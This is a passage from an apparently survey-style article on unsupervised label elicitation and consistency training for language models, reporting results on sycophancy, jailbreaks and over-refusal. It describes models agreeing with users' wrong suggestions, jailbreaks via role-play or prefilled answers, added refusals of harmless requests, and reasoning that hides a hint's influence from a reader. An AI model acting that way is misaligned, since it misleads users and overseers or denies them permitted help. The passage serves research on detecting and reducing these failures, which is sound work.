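| Blog author | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% | – |

On the blog task, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so the algorithm elicited an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. On the reply task, the algorithm outperformed training on single human labels, but a majority vote of four people determined the test answers.

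The researchers also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one with the algorithm's labels for 5,000 pairs of replies and one with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. Another Anthropic model gave the two similar average scores. The assistant trained on the algorithm's labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

The algorithm did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because the model had no way to infer this preference from the task of choosing the better poem. On the reply task, the algorithm also needed the logical rule. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict.

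### Simpler methods and harder data

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that much simpler methods could provide most of the benefit of correct labels on the same tasks. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so most of this gain must come from making the task and its format clearer. Giving the model its own predictions as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

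They also found that the rule for misconceptions used the answer key. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label if and only if their correct labels matched. If all the answers to a question are wrong and the model labels one as wrong, this rule makes it reject the others too. The leak may not explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell only moderately without the rule.

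The algorithm was also difficult to reproduce. On the reply task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them. Increasing the training set from 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly ten percentage points for training on correct labels, but mostly did not improve the simple unsupervised methods.

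Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then built harder datasets. They did not run the algorithm itself, but they tested Contrast-Consistent Search, the feeding back of predictions and several other methods. Three conditions caused trouble:

- **A more prominent property than truth.** When the prompt for a maths problem stated that a character agreed with one solution, most methods lost over ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
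- **Very few bad examples.** The task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were at least 99% safe. No unsupervised method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- **Questions without a factual answer.** The methods were about as confident about political opinions as about maths solutions.

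Combining several methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use such a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm, because users of the method would have no labels to detect it with.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied Wen and colleagues' algorithm to three sets of moral questions. People disagree about the right labels for these questions, so it would be even harder to notice if the algorithm had found a coherent but unintended set of values.

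*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) proposes that the pretrained model supplies the missing supervision, so these methods should work if its predictions are close to the truth. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers by their joint probability under the model. In its example, a model gives a 30% chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a 35% chance, but only a 17.5% chance together, so mayonnaise on both is more coherent.

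The most coherent pair of answers is therefore "mayonnaise" both times. Choosing this pair raises the chance that both answers are right from 17.5% to 30%, but it lowers the chance that each answer is right from 35% to 30%. So even when the model's probabilities are correct, maximising coherence can reduce the expected number of right answers.

### Answering as if the irrelevant text were absent

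Another approach trains a model to respond in the same way to related prompts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the general form as a penalty on the distance between a model's outputs, or its internal states, for two versions of an input. The formula does not include a correct answer, so a model that gave the same reply to every prompt would satisfy it perfectly.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, avoid that outcome by fixing one side of the comparison. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting it as role-play. In both cases, the model often responds well when the misleading text is removed from the prompt. The researchers record that response and train the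 model to give it when the misleading text is present. Chua and colleagues introduced this method earlier, and Irpan and colleagues added a version that matches the model's activations, instead of its answers, over the text that both prompts end with.

To test for sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to each multiple-choice question. The table shows how often the model avoided the suggestion:

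| Model | Before training | Trained to match answers | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

Accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion changed by less than two percentage points with the first method and by at most 2.5 with the second.

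Against jailbreaks, matching answers worked much better than matching activations, but it had a higher cost. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on four test sets were:

| Test set | Before training | Trained to match answers | Trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | 68% | 3% | 52% |
| Harmful requests answered, WildguardTest | 47% | 8% | 24% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 90% | 78% | 81% |
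| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98% | 73% | 95% |

The harmless requests were ones that look harmful, so the model would refuse ordinary requests less often. The increase in refusals is not surprising, because every response in the jailbreak training data was a refusal, and a model that refused everything would match them all. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding answers to harmless requests would correct this, but they did not include any in these experiments.

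Training treats the model's answer to the clean prompt as correct, so it preserves any errors in that answer. Before training, Gemma 3 27B answered about 81% of the exam questions correctly when the user suggested no answer. If it only learned to ignore suggestions completely, it would get the same 81% right when the user did suggest an answer, and it would repeat its wrong answers to the rest. Similarly, a model that answers a harmful request in its clean form would learn to answer it in every form. To prevent this, the researchers kept only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request. This filter is a test oracle, which is still needed because the relation doesn't establish whether the clean response is correct.

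The answers a model is trained to match can matter more than the relation it is trained to satisfy. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained against sycophancy with answers from the much older GPT-3.5. Its accuracy on the unmodified questions fell from 90% to 66%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

### Trained and held-out relations

When a model is trained to satisfy a relation, a low violation rate on that relation mainly shows that the training worked. A relation held out of training can still provide evidence about the model, but only if it can fail where the trained relation passes.

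For example, a network trained to compute sines using only the reflection relation could satisfy it by returning 2 sin x, like one of the faulty sine programs described earlier. Developers would miss this fault if they held out only the rule that sine is an odd function, because 2 sin x is also odd, but they would catch it by holding out the sum of squares.

The harmless requests served this purpose in the jailbreak experiment. They revealed an increase in refusals that the trained relation could not, because refusing more often makes that relation easier to satisfy.

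The evidence that gains carry over is strongest for new questions with a familiar kind of cue. Irpan and colleagues trained on three sets of questions and measured sycophancy on a fourth, but the user suggested a wrong answer in both training and testing. Their jailbreak tests mixed attack methods used in training with new ones, so the combined result does not show how well the defence works against new attacks alone.

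*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) tested two open models on kinds of misleading cue that were not used in training. Its method reduced how often the models followed these cues by about as much as a standard form of consistency training did. Testing on new kinds of cue gives better evidence of a general effect, although all the cues pushed the model towards a particular answer.

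The same paper addresses a side effect of matching whole responses. A clean response never mentions the user's hint, so a model that learns to copy it also learns not to mention the hint. If the hint still influences the answer, a person reading the model's reasoning is less likely to notice. The new method matches only how often the model follows a cue, and the trained models still mentioned the cues in most cases where they had before.

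There is less evidence that training on one relation improves a quite different one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to four more problems, including attacks in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's answer. Success on each problem after training for it shows that the method applies widely, but it doesn't show that one round of training protects against all of them. In the forecasting experiments, correcting for negation even made violations of another relation more common.

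A held-out relation can also lose its value as a test without entering the training data. If developers train twenty versions of a model and release the one that violates the relation least often, its low violation rate partly reflects that selection. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in the jailbreak experiments by choosing between versions on two sets of prompts and reporting results on four others.
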